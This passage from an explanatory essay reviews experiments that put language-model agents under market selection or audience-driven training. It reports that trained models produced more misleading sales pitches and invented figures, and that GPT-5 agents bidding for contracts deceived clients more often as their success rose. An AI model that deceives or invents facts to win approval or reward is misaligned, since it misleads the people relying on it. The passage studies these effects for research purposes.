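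In a complex cell, the descendants of the captured microbe can multiply only inside the cell, so their reproduction depends on its survival. Present AI systems spread very differently. A company can copy one model to millions of unrelated users and replace it within months, far less than a human generation. The model can therefore spread widely even if most of its users do badly.

Rainey and Hochberg present their idea as speculative, and even if a merger happened, it might not preserve what people value. The press release on idw says that many of the great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, even as they produced more complex and stable forms of life. The captured microbe's descendants, for example, are more numerous than ever but can no longer live outside the cell. The press release adds that the outcome for humans and AI will depend less on the technology than on how governments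 and other institutions shape the relationship.

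## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Boudry and his opponents argued about evolvable AI with very little experimental evidence of how AI agents change when they compete to survive. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues supplied some in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They had twenty agents do arithmetic and replaced those that went bankrupt with altered copies of those that made money.

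### A market for arithmetic

All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Under one payment rule, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. Under the other, it paid no fines but paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output.

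When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it. They then chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. This procedure meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

The agents had no memory and received no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy, so no agent could plan for the market it was in.

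The two rules were about equally harsh at the start. The average agent lost a little over 200 units a round under either, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round. The experimenters ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral condition, which had no payments and in which they removed two agents at random each round. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
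|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The prompts changed to match. Under fines, they came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations". Under token charges, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The average agent was still losing 60 units a round when the experiment stopped, so selection was still favouring shorter answers.

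### How an unpriced trait disappeared

The fall in accuracy from 37% to 10% is the most important result, because the rule in that market did not depend on accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the fall to correlated traits, which tend to change together because they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Animal breeders have long known this effect. In *Selection for long and short sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers bred fruit flies for how long they slept at night, and the flies' daytime sleep changed too.

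The agents' accuracy and token use both depended on whether they wrote out their working. A language model multiplies large numbers more accurately if it writes out the steps, and the experimenters had switched off the feature that lets the model reason at length before it replies. An agent that used 443 tokens, the final average under fines, would have lost 343 units a round under token charges and gone bankrupt in the third round. The charge eliminated the agents that wrote out their steps, and most of the accuracy was lost as a result.

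Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the language model rather than from selection. When agents were charged for tokens, the covariance between accuracy and number of successors in Price's equation was negative, although no rule penalised accuracy.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because this link was already well known. A designer aware of it could have broken it by giving the agents a calculator to let them answer both briefly and correctly. The greater danger comes from correlations that nobody discovers before a market starts selecting on one of the traits.

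### What the neutral condition can rule out

If the language model tended to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrote them, accuracy would rise even without selection. The neutral condition tested for this by keeping the rewriting but randomizing which agents were removed and which prompts were copied.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. If rewriting had no tendency to raise or lower accuracy, the probability of a result at least this extreme would be 0.039, or 0.117 after correcting for the paper's twelve tests. The corrected result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. But there were only ten runs, and the 29-point rise is about half the 57-point rise under fines. Rewriting may therefore account for a good deal of the larger rise, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

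Final accuracy was significantly higher under fines than in the neutral condition, so selection contributed something. Agents were also replaced more than twice as often in the neutral condition as in the market with fines, so the neutral condition probably overstates the effect rewriting alone would have had in that market. The evidence is too weak to tell whether selection or rewriting produced the longer answers under fines.

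The collapse under token charges is much better supported. Agents in that condition were replaced at almost exactly the same rate as in the neutral condition, and any bias in the rewriting seems to have worked in the opposite direction. One lineage can also come to dominate a population of twenty by chance, but chance should have raised accuracy in some runs and lowered it in others, and accuracy did not rise in any of the ten runs.

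### Training one model to win an audience

Competition can also change a model through training, without a population in which some agents survive and others do not. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title comes from Alexander's essay on Moloch, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, playing twenty characters, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the message most characters preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message.

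The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source material. A further model then checked new messages for problems. These are the percentages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in a speech | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
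| Invented figures in a speech | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a post | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Invented figures in a post | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer invented figures after training.

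The paper's headline numbers make the changes sound larger than they are. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase in Llama's share of misleading pitches, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. The change in Qwen's posts is more serious, since invented figures in them nearly tripled.

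El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by details such as age and income. Misleading pitches and populist language again became more common on average, but invented election figures did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts became slightly rarer. They also showed human volunteers pairs of sales pitches by Llama, and the volunteers preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices. This is evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, though it does not show that the false claims were the reason.

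The experiment supports the worry that systems rewarded for pleasing an audience may become less truthful. It does not test Alexander's claim that competitors can all give something up and end up no better off, because the trained models competed mainly against their untrained versions. But if two rival sellers both adopted the same trained model, his claim would hold, because each would again win about half the customers, and the customers would read more misleading pitches than before.

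Some experiments described as evolution don't involve selection. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts and then rewrote their own instructions once, based on what had happened. The share of GPT-5's statements that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%, even though nobody had told it that it could deceive, and its success rate rose from 6% to 48%. GPT-5 was learning from experience, and no agent died out or left successors. The client also had no way to check the bids, which made the market unusually favourable to deception.

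### Cooperation over generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) put a population of agents under selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using models that have since been superseded. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give away any share of its resources, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave. No two agents met more than once, so generosity could benefit an agent only through its reputation. The donor could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved earlier.

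After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average resources rose across generations, though only three of the five runs achieved lasting cooperation. With GPT-4o, average resources fell in all five runs, though the absolute decline was very small. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of at least 50%, while the other two began at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need some minimum of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. This would fit frequency-dependent selection that favours whatever is already common.

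Giving the agents a way to punish one another helped Claude but hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash. A donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters, which made their whole society poorer, while Claude agents almost never did it.

These results are harder to attribute to selection than those from the arithmetic market. The agents knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it. New Claude agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents tended to be less generous. Cooperation may therefore have spread partly because Claude writes generous strategies, whether or not those strategies helped agents survive. Without a neutral condition, Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the effect of this tendency from that of selection.

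Experiments with newer models have not settled whether selection favours cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four of these models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then had agents using those strategies compete in populations of twelve. When cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most frequent winner in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. But when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong by accident, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% that its starting numbers alone would predict.

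Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who tended to copy the AI model and attitude chosen by anyone earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did badly. Larger groups reduce the return on cooperating. In one of the games, each player can pay 1 unit into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. A contributor gets back half a unit of her own payment in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The players were also anonymous, so they could not single out a free rider for punishment. The farmers on Alexander's lake had the same difficulty.

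### What the arithmetic market shows about the scenarios

The arithmetic market is the clearest demonstration so far of one step in Bostrom's argument. A useful trait nearly disappeared because it consumed something the market charged for, although no agent wanted to lose it and no rule penalised it. Leisure or friendship could disappear from an economy of digital minds in the same way. However, a market can also preserve a trait that earns nothing in itself. The market with fines kept long written working because accurate answers depended on it. Enjoyment or consciousness might also survive if good work depends on them.

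The experimenters' payment rule made it easy for agents to lose accuracy, because it paid for wrong answers, which a real buyer would stop doing. Paying only for correct answers might not have prevented the loss. Suppose the buyer pays 100 units for each correct answer and still charges one unit per token. An agent with the final averages from the token market (10% accuracy and 160 tokens) would lose 150 units a round, while one with the averages from the market with fines (94% and 443 tokens) would lose 349. The less accurate agent would still last longer unless a correct answer were worth more than about 337 units. Pilgrim and colleagues propose a market that prices both accuracy and token use as a next step, which could test this.

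The buyer must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. This is easy in arithmetic but often difficult with legal or medical advice, where an error may be discovered only years later. Most providers charge for or limit tokens, so the pressure towards short answers is realistic. It is most likely to do harm where nobody checks the work.

The experiment is less informative about who controls reproduction. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, a review of laboratory work on worms, distinguishes breeding for a chosen trait from letting any trait that raises fitness spread. The arithmetic market resembles the second method, since the experimenters did not choose inaccurate agents to copy. But they wrote the payment rule, did the copying and could stop at any time, so the experiment was closer to the breeder scenario than to an ecosystem. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses a similar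 market as an engineering tool. Agents that earn more survive longer and are more likely to give rise to new ones.

The populations were also small and short-lived, and only their prompts evolved. A prompt can bring out or suppress abilities a model already has, but 25 rounds of rewriting could not give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a new way of multiplying. Selection was unusually strong. An accurate agent in the token market could go bankrupt in three rounds, while one that used fewer than 100 tokens could survive indefinitely. In the same time, the population growing at 5% in the earlier example would have barely gained on its rivals growing at 4%.
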